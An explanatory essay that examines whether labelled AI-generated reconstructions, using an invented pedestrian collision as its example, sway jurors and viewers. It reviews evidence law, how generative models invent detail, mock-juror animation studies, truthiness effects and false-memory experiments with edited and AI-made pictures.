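# AI-generated reconstructions and illustrations in courts, journalism and policy: do they distort judgment even when labelled?

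## What an illustration is and what generative AI adds to it

Courts, newsrooms and governments often have to judge events that no camera recorded, and drawings, scale models and computer animations have long helped people follow them. Generative AI, software that produces new images or video from a written description or an existing picture, now lets almost anyone turn a witness's memory or an investigator's theory into something that looks like footage. Many people who make such pictures call them illustrations or attach a label saying that AI made or altered the material. Lawyers, psychologists, journalists and regulators disagree about whether this disclosure is enough, or whether the pictures still shape what viewers believe, remember and decide.

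Deepfakes, AI-made or AI-altered media that appear to be authentic records of a real person, place or event, raise a different worry. Feigenson and Carney (2025), in *Generative AI as Courtroom Evidence*, think most lawyers will avoid them, because knowingly introducing one would almost always involve perjury by a witness or fraud by the lawyer. They expect generative AI to reach the courtroom mainly through people who want to present the facts more clearly, for instance by generating a camera angle that none of the original footage had. Runyon (2025), in *AI evidence in jury trials*, reports that a panel of court specialists similarly distinguished acknowledged AI evidence, whose origin everyone knows, from unacknowledged AI evidence such as deepfakes. Accident reconstruction was one example of how acknowledged evidence could help jurors, so a road accident makes a fair test case.

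### The terms, applied to one collision

In an invented case, a car hits and kills a pedestrian at night on a residential street. The driver remembers almost nothing, and nobody else saw the crash. Police find a 12-metre skid mark with the car stopped at its end, and a scuff from the pedestrian's shoe that puts the point of impact where the skid begins.

An engineer who testifies that a car was travelling at between 35 and 50 km/h is making a claim of fact. It can be wrong, and the other side can ask how she arrived at it. Material that a party offers to prove such a claim, like a police photograph of the car's skid mark, is substantive evidence. The committee note in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, the text that became Federal Rule of Evidence 107, defines an illustrative aid as a presentation "offered not as evidence but rather to assist the trier of fact", which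 means the judge or jury. A street plan with arrows on it is a typical example.

The older phrase "demonstrative evidence" is used inconsistently. *Admitting AI Art as Demonstrative Evidence*, a law review article, treats it as another name for illustrative evidence, while the rulemakers reserve it for material that proves a disputed fact. In their report, read here in a copy from the Colorado Judicial Branch (2025), the rulemakers acknowledge that the distinction between illustrative and demonstrative material is "sometimes a difficult one to draw".

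A reconstruction depicts how somebody thinks a particular past event happened. Evidence law divides moving reconstructions by where the motion comes from. An animation depicts a witness's account, so if the engineer tells an artist to make the car go at 42 km/h, it goes at 42 km/h. A simulation computes the outcome from data and a model. The engineer's speed range is a very small simulation of this sort. When a car skids to a stop, its speed at the start of the skid is roughly

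v = √(2μgd)

where d is the length of the mark, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the friction between tyre and road. A shower passed over at about the time of the crash, and nobody knows whether it had started. If the road was wet and μ was 0.4, the formula gives 35 km/h. If it was dry and μ was 0.82, it gives 50 km/h. The technique does not settle the legal role: the committee note lists computer simulations among its examples of possible illustrative aids, and a party could also offer one as proof.

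Now suppose that somebody types a description of the crash into a video generator. What comes out mixes material of very different standing.

| On screen | Where it comes from | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Skid mark | Measured | A few centimetres |
| Point of impact | Measured | Perhaps half a metre |
| Speed of the car | Inferred from the skid | Anything from 35 to 50 km/h |
| Pedestrian's face | Invented | The expression, and the likeness too unless the maker supplies a photograph |
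| Pedestrian's gait | Invented | Walking, hurrying or stumbling |
| Street light | Invented | Whether the lamp was on and how far it reached |
| Driver's gaze | Invented | The road, a phone, anywhere |

An ordinary animation also has to show the driver's face and where the driver is looking. But if an animator chose to make the driver look down, a lawyer can ask why. In a generated video, the direction of the driver's gaze may not have been chosen by anyone.

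### How a model fills in what the prompt leaves open

Many image generators are diffusion models. In training, a program adds random noise to millions of real pictures, and a neural network learns to predict the noise so that it can be removed. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided at each step by the user's text prompt. An enormous number of pictures could fit a prompt such as "a car hits a pedestrian at night", and the one the system produces depends on the starting noise and on the patterns in the training pictures.

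In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) studied when this happens. They trained a language model to answer questions about a finished image from the internal activity of an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, partway through its 28 steps. Many questions concerned details that the prompt had left out. For example, the prompt "capital letter a" produced a dark green letter. By step 6 the language model could answer fairly well about layout, lighting and viewpoint, but its answers about clothing, hair, texture and colour improved considerably in later steps. The study covers one generator, and a detail may be present before the language model can read it. Even so, the results suggest that in an image of the collision, the brightness of the street would be among the first details to settle, before the pedestrian's coat.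 That brightness bears on whether the driver could have seen anybody.

*Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (Kasaei and Rohban, 2025) sorts such additions into objects, attributes and relations. Its examples are a rider added to a horse, a doctor always shown as a man in a white coat, and a leash added between a man and a dog. It is a position paper and does not measure how often such additions occur. Invented relations seem the most dangerous of the three in a reconstruction, since a trial over the collision would largely be about who moved into whose path, which is a relation.

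Simonen, Kiviniemi and Johnston (2025), in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, note that text-to-image models always produce an output, even when the prompt contains terms unknown to them. They analysed more than 750,000 images from the generator Midjourney and found that unrelated prompts of this kind could lead to closely similar default images.

AI-generated images are equally detailed everywhere because they resemble the photographs the generator was trained on, which had no blank patches. In a crash reconstruction, the same procedure produces the skid mark and the driver's eyes, and nothing in the image shows which of them is based on evidence. A police artist can leave a face blank or draw a dotted line to show what is unknown. The user of a generator can ask for grey mannequins on a bare road, but has to think of it and loses most of the realism.

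### From a range to a single speed

The engineer can say the car was travelling at between 35 and 50 km/h, but a video has to show a particular speed, which somebody or something must pick. At 24 frames a second, a car moves 41 centimetres between frames at 35 km/h and 58 at 50 km/h. If the pedestrian comes into view when the car is 30 metres away, the car takes 3.1 seconds to arrive at the lower speed and 2.2 at the higher. A viewer who wonders whether the driver had time to brake will see one of those answers, or one in between, with no sign that the others were equally possible. Two videos, one at each end of the range, would be more honest, though each would still show a particular face and particular lighting.

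A generated video may show a car moving at a different speed from the one its maker chose. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Pulse of Motion* that video models learn from a mix of ordinary footage, slow motion and time-lapse, usually without information about which is which. They built a tool that estimates from the motion in a clip how fast it should play, and applied it to clips that 17 model configurations had generated from 100 prompts, none of which mentioned speed. Google's Veo 3.1 Fast saved its clips at 24 frames a second, but the motion in them matched about 36. Such a clip plays at roughly two thirds of natural speed, so a car meant to be doing 42 km/h would look as if it were doing 28, which is outside the engineer's range. OpenAI's Sora 2 came closer, saving its clips at 30 frames a second when the motion matched 36. These figures are averages, and the speed varied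 a lot from clip to clip. Newer models may do better, but a maker who relies on one would have to check.

### Sharpening a blurred clip

Suppose a doorbell camera recorded a crash in a few dark, blurry frames, and someone wants to sharpen them. Traditional tools brighten the picture or enlarge it with a fixed formula that computes each new pixel from its neighbours. Generative enhancement instead adds plausible detail that the camera did not record, based on patterns in other pictures.

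Sharpening a blurry image is difficult because many sharp images shrink to the same blurry one. In *VHA*, Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026) show a case in which the software turned a building into a rock formation. They had 200 people compare 540 sharpened pictures with the true originals and rate how much the software had lost, changed or made up. Standard automatic scores of picture quality were almost unrelated to those ratings, and one widely used score, MUSIQ, had a correlation of about zero. A crisp, natural look is therefore poor evidence that a sharpened picture is faithful to the original.

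There is a mathematical reason to expect this. In *Looks Too Good To Be True*, Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) define the inherent uncertainty of a restoration problem as what remains unknown about the true scene given the degraded picture. They prove that the smallest uncertainty any method can achieve rises as its output becomes more realistic, and reaches at least twice the inherent uncertainty when the output is statistically indistinguishable from real pictures. The speed range illustrates why. If every speed from 35 to 50 km/h is equally likely, the midpoint has a typical error of 4.3 km/h. A speed drawn at random from the range has a typical error of 6.1 km/h, and its squared error is exactly double, because the uncertainty about the truth and the randomness of the draw add up. A cautious restoration resembles the midpoint, since it averages many possible faces into a blur,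 while a realistic one resembles the random draw, since it has to show one particular face.

In 2024, a Washington State court excluded AI-enhanced video from *State v. Puloka*, a triple-homicide prosecution that Resch describes in *When AI Invents the Pixels*. The defence had offered about ten seconds of bystander iPhone video that its expert had processed with a commercial AI tool. The prosecution's expert testified that the tool had multiplied the number of pixels by roughly 16, so that software had generated most of what a juror would see, and that it had also removed information. In the court's words, the enhanced version "does not show with integrity what actually happened". The jury saw the original.

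### Why a label might not be enough

Three findings from psychology explain why people who know perfectly well that a picture is an illustration might still rely on it.

Source monitoring is working out where a memory came from. According to the framework in *Monitoring what is real*, memories contain no tags naming their source, so people infer it from features such as sound, colour and setting. A news story remembered with voices but no images, for example, probably came from the radio. A juror who later remembers the driver glancing down will remember colour and movement, much as after real footage. Gander, Szita and colleagues (2023), in *Memory of Fictional Information*, add that a notice shown during viewing that something is fictional may be unavailable at recall. They cite a study whose participants knew they were reading a made-up story but still came to believe that the Atlantic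 is the largest ocean. However, they also hold that people generally keep fiction and fact apart.

Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021) describe the truthiness effect, in which people more often accept a claim as true when a related photograph accompanies it, even one that proves nothing, such as a picture of a thermometer beside a claim about thermometers. The best-supported explanation is that the photograph makes the claim easier to picture, so it feels familiar when people judge it, and they take that feeling as a sign of truth. The Jury Expert's *The Truthiness of Visual Evidence* (2013) applied this argument to courtroom visuals. Much of the evidence, however, concerns trivia statements and still photographs, and *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* notes that while repetition reliably makes claims seem truer, other ways of making claims easier to process, such as sharper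 visual contrast, have given mixed results.

Continued influence is the lasting effect of information on judgment after people learn that it is false. *The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and its Resistance to Correction* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard experiment, in which participants read that arson probably caused a fire and then read a retraction. They often go on reasoning as if there had been an arsonist, even when they can recall the retraction. One explanation is that people store the information in memory with a "false" tag but sometimes recall it without the tag. *Did he or didn't he?* reports mixed results for impressions of people and suggests that the effect occurs only when the information fits a larger story, as the cause of an event does. A driver's lowered gaze would fit well, since it would explain why the skid mark begins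 only at the point of impact. The parallel is imperfect because participants in these studies first believe the information, whereas an honest illustrator never presents the gaze as fact. Experiments in which viewers knew in advance that a video was fake are a closer match.

### Two positions

On one view, a labelled picture is harmless because everyone knows what it is. Adults watch films about real events without taking the dialogue for a transcript. In *From AI labels to trust*, participants judged AI-generated videos less authentic when the videos carried an AI label. In court, a judge can explain an illustration's limited purpose to the jury, and the other side can challenge it. Defenders can also point out that jurors who only hear a collision described will still picture it, each differently, and no one can object to what they imagine.

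Opponents reply that a picture has to specify details even when it is labelled. An engineer can limit her testimony to what her evidence supports, but a video has to show the driver looking somewhere. The label "AI-generated illustration" applies to the whole frame, so it doesn't help viewers tell the measured skid mark from the invented gaze. The label study also gives opponents some support, since the label had no direct effect on trust or on people's intention to share the videos. Jurors who imagined the scene for themselves would picture different details, which might conflict when they deliberated, but a video gives all twelve the same invented detail.

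Both sides can accept that viewers understand the label. They disagree about whether viewers apply that knowledge to each detail when they decide. An experiment could test this by showing one group of mock jurors a reconstruction with the driver looking down and another group the same reconstruction with the driver looking ahead, and telling both groups that the direction of the driver's gaze is invented. If jurors take the label into account, the two groups should blame the driver equally.

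## Computer animations shown to mock jurors

Nobody appears to have run that experiment with AI-generated video. But since the 1990s, psychologists and law professors have shown computer animations to mock jurors. These are volunteers who read or watch a trial, usually a shortened one, and then give a verdict. The animations of that period were plainly computer graphics, so viewers already knew most of what a label would have told them.

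Many lawyers at the time believed that an animation could win a case, and some judges feared that it could. In 1994 a federal court in Pennsylvania cited the adage that seeing is believing and concluded that "the jury may give undue weight to an animated reconstruction of the accident". Bennett, Leibman and Fetter (1999) quote that ruling in *Seeing is believing; or is it?* and object that the evidence for such claims was largely anecdotal.

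### A fall from a building

Kassin and Dunn (1997) ran one of the earliest experiments, in which mock jurors had to decide whether a man who fell to his death had slipped or jumped. According to an account in The Psychologist, the main clue was how far from the building his body lay, which Kassin and Dunn set at either 5 to 10 feet or 20 to 25 feet. Some mock jurors only heard about the distance, while others also saw an animation of the fall.

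The distance matters because a falling body keeps roughly the horizontal speed it had at the edge. A fall from 25 metres, for instance, takes about 2.3 seconds. To land 5 to 10 feet out, the man would have had to leave the edge at 0.7 to 1.4 metres per second, the speed of a stumble or a walk. To land 20 to 25 feet out, he would have needed about 3 metres per second, a jogging pace that few people would reach by slipping.

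Verdicts followed how far out the body lay more closely after an animation that fitted the physical evidence than after spoken testimony alone. But when the animation contradicted that evidence, for example by showing a slip although the body lay far out, verdicts moved towards the animation. *Computer-generated images influence trial results*, by the psychologist Gareth Norris, also distinguishes between animations that helped jurors and animations that misled them.

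*The influence of computer generated animations on juror decision making* (Norris, 2014) links the result to the mock jurors' poor understanding of how objects fall. That explanation seems right. An animator can make a slipping man land anywhere, and a viewer who can't work out the fall won't notice the error. The label "illustration only" would not have pointed it out. A simulation that computed the fall from the laws of motion would at least have put the body in a physically possible place.

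A later experiment, Rempel and Burke's *Technology on trial* (2023), found a similar effect in a homicide case. In it, 238 undergraduates read the transcript of a fictional second-degree murder trial. The defendant's account either agreed or conflicted with the other evidence, and it came with no visual aid, a still image or an animation. Across both versions of the account, the odds of acquittal were about five times as high with the animation. If 30% of jurors would otherwise have acquitted, for example, that would raise the figure to nearly 70%. Rempel and Burke concluded that whether this influence helps or harms depends on whether the animation agrees with the rest of the evidence, but in a real trial people disagree about what the evidence shows.

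### Plane crashes and car crashes

Animations do not always have such effects. Dunn, Salovey and Feigenson (2006), in *The Jury Persuaded (and Not)*, found that an animation influenced mock jurors in a plane crash case but not in a car crash case. They suggested that familiarity explained the difference. Most adults have sat in a car and can picture a collision from a spoken description, but few can picture an aircraft's last seconds, so an animation of a plane crash adds more. This explanation is plausible, but the cases may also have differed in other ways, such as the strength of the evidence or the quality of the animation.

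Bennett and colleagues had already found a result that fits it. They filmed a four-hour mock trial closely based on a real Indiana case, in which a 16-year-old pulled out of a side road into the path of a pizza company's van and suffered severe brain injuries. The family's expert testified that the van was going 50 miles per hour when it hit her car, and that at a steady 40 it would have missed her by about 62 feet. The 525 student jurors formed 83 juries, which deliberated for up to two hours. Forty-five juries saw seven simulations of the expert's scenarios, lasting about two minutes in total. The other 38 saw an aerial photograph and a chart, and heard the same conclusions.

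The simulations made no significant difference. The researchers suspected that two minutes of graphics had been overlooked in a four-hour trial, so they repeated the experiment with 104 students who decided individually, and stopped the film right after the expert's testimony. Students who saw the simulations rated them as high-quality evidence, but again their verdicts did not differ significantly from those of students who had not seen them.

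| Share of fault assigned to | Full trial, with simulations | Full trial, without | Film stopped after expert, with simulations | Film stopped after expert, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza company | 17.2% | 21.2% | 43.2% | 39.1% |
| State of Indiana, for the dangerous junction | 19.0% | 16.1% | 17.0% | 18.1% |
| Injured driver | 63.8% | 62.7% | 39.8% | 42.8% |

Students whose film stopped after the family's expert gave the injured driver about 40% of the blame, while juries that saw the whole trial, including the company's own expert and closing argument, gave her more than 60%. This is the largest gap in these figures, and it is unrelated to the graphics. Some of it may come from deliberation, since only the full-trial juries deliberated. Still, it seems to count against a worry that Norris raises from a mathematical model of juror decisions, in which a sufficiently compelling exhibit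 acts as a "critical event" that fixes a juror's opinion so that later testimony no longer matters.

The experiments could have missed a modest effect. The test statistics that Bennett and colleagues report imply a margin of error for the company's share of the blame of about 8 percentage points either way in the full trial and about 10 in the shortened one. Neither experiment would reliably have detected a five-point increase caused by the animation, which could matter a great deal to the parties.

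Bennett and colleagues also asked jurors who had seen the simulations whether these had made them blame the company more. In the full trial 38% agreed, although their juries had, if anything, blamed the company slightly less than the other juries did. In the real case, interviews with jurors had convinced the family's lawyer that the simulations were decisive. Jurors' reports of what influenced them are evidently weak evidence, which is a reason to prefer experiments to interviews and not to rely on a juror's assurance that an illustration had no influence.

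Like Dunn and colleagues, Bennett and colleagues pointed to jurors' experience, since most of their jurors could drive. They also thought that jurors assemble the evidence into a story, and that once the story is coherent, a more vivid version of the same point adds little. This is close to Pennington and Hastie's "story model", which Norris describes as perhaps the most widely accepted account of how jurors decide.

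Other work on road accidents casts doubt on the idea that familiarity protects jurors in general. Norris lists experiments in which the colours, camera angle or order of animated sequences changed people's judgments, including judgments of speed and blame in traffic accidents. A University of Illinois release describes a study of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows that it happened, among 117 undergraduates. Animated re-creations of highway crashes, a familiar kind of accident, could produce twice as much bias as the traditional text and diagrams. This bias matters because a verdict on negligence depends on what the driver should have foreseen.

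These results may differ because of what the animations added. In the pizza van trial, the expert stated the essential facts aloud in both versions, so the simulations repeated information that all the jurors heard. In the colour and angle experiments, the choice of depiction itself conveyed information. If that difference explains the results, the failure to find an effect in the pizza van trial is little evidence that a generated video of the pedestrian's death would not sway jurors, because the video would show the driver's lowered gaze even though no one had testified to it. Familiarity would still be worth testing directly, for instance by showing the same crash to drivers and to people who have never driven.

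### Slow motion and intent

Playback speed is a choice of depiction that also affects how people interpret authentic footage. Converse, Caruso and Burns (2016), in *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent*, ran four experiments with 1,610 people, using surveillance footage of a real murder and broadcast replays of violent contact in American football. People who watched in slow motion could see the act as more intentional than those who watched at normal speed, partly because they felt the person had more time to act. According to Chicago Booth's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict*, that feeling persisted even when viewers knew how much time had actually passed.

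This last detail bears on labels because the viewers had an accurate correction, expressed in seconds, and it did not remove the impression that the pictures gave them. The footage was real, so the bias cannot have come from invented content.

Showing people the footage at both normal speed and in slow motion reduced the bias but did not eliminate it, according to four further experiments with 2,737 people that Bownds (2016) reports in *Slow motion increases perceived intent*. For the murder footage, Medical Xpress (2016) reports that people who saw both versions were just under twice as likely to vote for first-degree murder, presumably compared with those who saw only normal speed. Prosecutors in a murder case against a man named Lewis had argued that the jurors could not be biased because they had seen both versions. WTTW's *Actions Seen as More Intentional in Slow Motion, Study Finds*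 reports that the law professor Rob Owen found the results troubling because intent helps separate degrees of homicide.

The maker of a generated reconstruction might introduce slow motion by accident, because some video models produce clips that play slower than real time. At two thirds of natural speed, the 2.2 seconds that the driver in the invented collision had at 50 km/h would last 3.3 seconds. It is unknown whether such mild slowing changes judgments. But jurors can usually see that a replay in court is slow, whereas they may have no normal-speed version of a generated clip to compare it with.

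### Telling jurors to disregard what they have seen

Courts rely heavily on instructions from the judge. The judge tells jurors to disregard anything they should not have heard. If material is admissible for only one purpose, the judge gives a limiting instruction, which tells jurors to use it only for that purpose. Illustrative aids call for a limiting instruction.

Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, pooled 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and instructions to ignore it did not effectively remove its influence. They also found signs that jurors comply better when the judge explains the ruling. A Stetson University (2025) note on limiting instructions quotes an earlier review by Lieberman and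 Arndt, which called such instructions "relatively ineffective" at best and warned that they could backfire by drawing attention to the material. Appeals courts have nonetheless repeatedly held that an instruction to disregard is a sufficient safeguard, according to *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, a study of possible ways to help jurors follow such instructions.

How far this applies to illustrations is debatable. Jurors may use forbidden evidence because they believe it. An illegally obtained confession may still be true, so a juror who wants the right result has a motive to consider it. No juror has that motive to rely on a gaze that a computer made up. On the other hand, a limiting instruction is more complicated than an instruction to disregard, because it lets jurors use the picture for one purpose but not another. Jurors may not be able to use the picture to understand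 the engineer's account without also starting to believe it.

The finding about reasons suggests that a useful instruction might tell jurors which detail to distrust and why, rather than only that the video is an illustration. For example, a judge could say, "No evidence shows where the driver was looking, and the video's maker did not choose the direction."

### From 1990s graphics to generated video

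No published mock-juror experiment seems to have tested a labelled AI-generated reconstruction. The nearest evidence on whether viewers apply what they know about a picture's status comes from a conference abstract, *Effects of Computer-Generated Visual Evidence on Mock Jurors’ Legal Judgments* (Park and Lee, 2020). Participants read about a case with or without visual evidence. They could tell illustrative evidence from substantive evidence, but they still found the defendant more liable when there were visuals. Critics of labels would predict this result. However, the abstract gives no sample size, and visuals can also raise liability legitimately by making a sound case easier to follow. Separating this effect from distortion would require illustrations whose details are known to be invented.

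The older experiments may also overstate or understate the effect of animations on real juries. Most of the participants were students, and most decided alone. The 83 juries in the pizza van trial did deliberate, and they showed no effect. Deliberation might help if one juror reminds the others that nobody knows where the driver was looking, or it might reinforce a detail they all saw. Norris adds that mock verdicts have no consequences, and that experiments isolate one exhibit, which would face cross-examination and competing testimony in a real trial.

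Bennett and colleagues' volunteers also reached their decisions within hours, while the trial behind their script lasted thirteen days. Norris cites an experiment by Morell in which people who saw an animation alongside expert testimony remembered more after two weeks than people who saw still pictures. Better recall is an advantage when the animation is accurate, but jurors who forget which details the expert vouched for may remember invented ones as fact.

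An animation from 1997 looked like a moving diagram, and was crude enough to remind viewers throughout that somebody had drawn it. With a photorealistic video, viewers have only the label to remind them. Newer images might therefore have larger effects, although the students in Bennett and colleagues' second experiment already thought the graphics of their day were very good, and their verdicts did not significantly change.

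## Edited pictures and false memories

Mock trials can show that a picture changed verdicts but reveal little about how. Psychologists have looked for the mechanism in simpler experiments, which test whether a photograph makes people believe a statement or whether an altered picture changes what they remember seeing.

### Photographs that prove nothing

In 2012 a team led by the psychologist Eryn Newman showed students the names of celebrities, many of them obscure, and asked for quick judgments. Half judged the claim "This famous person is alive" and half the claim "This famous person is dead". Some names came with a photograph of the celebrity at work, such as a politician at a podium. When the name was unfamiliar, the photograph made students more likely to accept whichever claim they were judging. A picture of someone giving a speech is no evidence that the speaker has died, so the students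 can't have been weighing it as evidence in the ordinary sense. A photograph of macadamia nuts likewise made students more likely to accept the trivia claim that macadamias belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches.

This is the truthiness effect, and it probably occurs at least partly because the claim is easy to picture. People may also search a photograph for support. Newman, Garry and colleagues report in *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts* that one volunteer, thinking aloud, accepted the macadamia claim because the nuts "kind of look like peaches".

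The effect of a related photograph is small. In one of their experiments, 65 students at a British university rated false trivia claims from 1 (definitely false) to 9 (definitely true). The average rating was 5.06 without a photograph and 5.25 with a related one. Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues (2020), in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, put the average effect in earlier work at a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. The Jury Expert cites an experiment in which the effect lasted for up to two days.

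The effect also seems to depend on contrast. In most of these experiments, each person judged some claims with photographs and others without. The effect disappeared in two experiments by Newman and colleagues, with 301 people each, in which a person saw related photographs with every claim, unrelated photographs with every claim, or no photographs. They argue that a claim feels true when it is easier to take in than expected, and that people who see only illustrated claims have no harder ones to compare them with. If that carries over to a trial, an animation would help one side most when the other has only words.

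Other researchers have failed to find the effect even with mixed claims. Nadarevic and colleagues ran three experiments, with between 64 and 91 participants, in which pictures raised ratings by at most 0.05 on a six-point scale. The source mattered far more. In the first experiment, statements averaged 4.36 when they came from an expert institution or journal and 3.73 when they came from an unqualified layperson. These results do not rule out the truthiness effect, because the samples were large enough to reliably detect only medium-sized effects, and the truthiness effect is smaller. In *Photographs and the Misinformation Effect*, by Bogart, Loftus and colleagues, misleading information distorted people's answers as usual, but photographs that proved nothing did not make them answer "true" more often.

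A reconstruction differs from a picture of macadamia nuts because it shows the disputed event itself. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may treat a photograph related to a claim as tentative evidence, even when it proves nothing, because somebody chose to show it. A video of the driver looking down would encourage that inference much more strongly. Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) found that people were more likely to believe false headlines when the accompanying AI-generated images looked realistic and seemed to provide strong evidence, which gives this some support. The trivia experiments therefore probably understate how much a reconstruction can affect belief.

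### A balloon ride that never happened

Research on doctored pictures and memory goes back to an experiment that Wade, Garry and colleagues published in 2002. They asked adults to reminisce about four childhood photographs of themselves, one of which the researchers had altered to show a hot-air balloon ride that never took place. Over three interviews, the participants also tried to imagine the scene. By the end, half described partial or complete memories of the ride.

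The interviews and the imagining also contributed to the false memories. Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* that the experiment had no group that received the same false story in words. Garry and Wade later made that comparison, as Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2023) describe in *Face/Off*. A misleading text about the balloon ride produced false memories in 80% of readers, compared with 50% of those who saw the doctored photograph. One possible reason is that readers, unlike people shown a photograph, have to imagine the ride for themselves and may later mistake what they imagined for a memory.

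Doctored pictures can also alter memories of public events. According to Medical Xpress' *Researchers find memory can be manipulated by photos* (2007), people who saw altered images of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protest and a 2003 anti-war protest in Rome recalled both events as bigger and more violent than they were. This study did not compare the pictures with text either.

### AI edits in *Synthetic Human Memories*

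In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues repeated this kind of work with generative AI. The team, mostly from the MIT Media Lab, included Elizabeth Loftus, who established that information people receive after an event can alter their memory of it.

They recruited 200 Americans online and divided them into four groups of 50. Everyone first spent two minutes looking through 24 photographs of daily life, news and documentary subjects, and then played Pac-Man for two minutes. After that, each group saw a different second set:

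- the same photographs again (the control group);
- the photographs after Adobe Photoshop's AI tools had changed 12 of the 24;
- five-second videos that Dream Machine, a video generator from the company Luma, had made from the original photographs;
- five-second videos that Dream Machine had made from the edited set.

Some edits changed people, for example a woman's expression or a runner's ethnicity. Others added objects such as a military vehicle or a stop sign, or affected the environment by removing evidence of melting ice or changing the time of day.

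Participants then answered a question about each original photograph, such as whether they remembered the bride smiling. A copy of the picture with the relevant detail masked appeared beside the question. They could agree, disagree or say they were unsure, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers counted a wrong answer as a false memory.

| Second set | Original photos | Videos of originals | Edited photos | Videos of edited photos |
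|---|---|---|---|---|
| False memories, all 12 edits | 18.9% | 23.7% | 31.4% | 38.7% |
| Edits to people | 19.0% | 24.0% | 41.8% | 45.3% |
| Edits to objects | 15.6% | 18.7% | 20.9% | 36.7% |
| Edits to the environment | 9.5% | 16.0% | 24.8% | 33.3% |
| Confidence in false memories (1 to 7) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 5.4 |

Compared with the control group, false memories were 1.25 times as common in participants who saw videos of the original photographs, 1.67 times in those who saw edited photographs and 2.05 times in those who saw videos of edited photographs. The average participant got 2.3 of the 12 details wrong in the control group and 4.6 in the group that saw videos of edited photographs. That group was also 1.19 times as confident in its false memories as the control group.

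The evidence that editing caused errors is much stronger than the evidence that animation did. The researchers report no significant difference in false memories between the control group and people who saw videos made from the original photographs. They also don't report one between people who saw edited photographs and people who saw videos made from them, although correct answers fell significantly, from 54% to 44%.

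Edits to people produced the most false memories. The researchers say that edits to the environment produced the steepest rise, to 2.2 times the control rate, but the averages they list make it 3.5 times. If 2.2 is right, edits to people and objects produced slightly steeper rises, to 2.4 and 2.3 times. Any ranking is shaky with only 12 edited pictures. Still, a crash video has to supply details like the ones edited here, including a person's expression and the level of daylight.

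The size of the overall effect depends partly on the comparison. The control group saw the true picture twice, which presumably refreshed their memory, while the others saw it once. A group that saw no second set would probably have made more errors than the control group, which would have made the ratios smaller. The researchers also tested everyone within minutes, so the experiment can't show how long the false memories last.

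### What participants knew about the editing

The researchers disclosed the use of AI, but only vaguely. Participants read in the introduction that they would see a set of images followed by "filtered" versions, and would then give feedback on the filter. All four groups saw the second set labelled "AI-enhanced image", but the researchers did not tell them which details had changed.

The 38.7% false-memory rate was for labelled media, so a label of this sort does not prevent errors. Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that passive labels may be insufficient. But every group saw the label, so the experiment can't show how much, if at all, it reduced false memories.

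The wording of the label matters too, because someone who reads "AI-enhanced" may expect brighter colours and would have no reason to suspect that a military vehicle had been added. Some of the errors may be reasonable guesses, since a participant who couldn't recall whether the bride was smiling, and who took the second picture for a polished copy of the first, would sensibly answer from the second. A label saying "AI added the vehicle" would be a much better test of whether people can set aside a detail they know to be false, but no such follow-up appears to have been published.

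In an older study, *Changing Beliefs about Past Public Events with Believable and Unbelievable Doctored Photographs*, Nash showed people a genuine photograph of the 2012 Olympic torch relay in London or one doctored to include protesters and unrest. Some people also saw a written disclaimer that the doctored picture was inauthentic. In two further experiments, on the 2011 royal wedding, Nash made some of the fakes deliberately poor. The doctored pictures had small effects on some of the participants' beliefs about the events, and the effects were comparable when the fakery was obvious. Nash suggests that a picture can affect people through familiarity and mental imagery even when they don't believe it. Of the evidence here, this most directly supports critics of labels, though with effects this small, a modest benefit from the disclaimer would be hard to detect.

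People may also forget the label. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency photograph or a matching AI image, sometimes with a credit or an AI label. Participants later had poor recall of where the picture came from. Jurors might do better if a judge explained an image's origin, since news readers have little reason to memorise it. Jurors may also see a reconstruction several times, in the opening statement, during the expert's testimony and in closing. Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026), in *Registered report*, found that people judged images they had seen before more credible than new ones, whether the images were genuine or AI-generated.

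Labels do affect belief at the moment of viewing, but they can also make people doubt true information. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* describes two survey experiments with 11,044 people, in which labels on AI images also reduced belief in the posts the images accompanied, including true ones. In the crash video, a label might similarly lead jurors to doubt the measured skid mark as well as the invented gaze.

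### Remakes that no studio made

Murphy and colleagues tested deepfakes of films by showing 436 people descriptions of six remakes each, two of them invented. Participants were told that the study was about opinions of recent remakes. One invented remake starred Will Smith in *The Matrix*, and another starred Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie in *The Shining*. Three of the six descriptions came with a short clip, and any clip of an invented film was a deepfake made by an internet user.

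On average, 49% of participants falsely remembered an invented film remake. Some recalled it as better than the original, including 41% of those who remembered the invented *Captain Marvel* remake.

| Invented remake | Remembered after text and deepfake clip | Remembered after text alone |
|---|---|---|
| *Captain Marvel* | 75% | 70% |
| *Indiana Jones* | 42% | 44% |
| *The Matrix* | 39% | 45% |
| *The Shining* | 40% | 39% |

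None of the differences was significant, and the averages across the four films were almost identical, at 49% with a clip and 49.5% without. Participants counted as remembering a film even if they said they had only heard of it, which is a loose standard. The study also did not measure how many people would claim to have heard of any plausible remake, so 49% may overstate how many false memories it created. Neither problem favours text over video, so the comparison between them is still valid.

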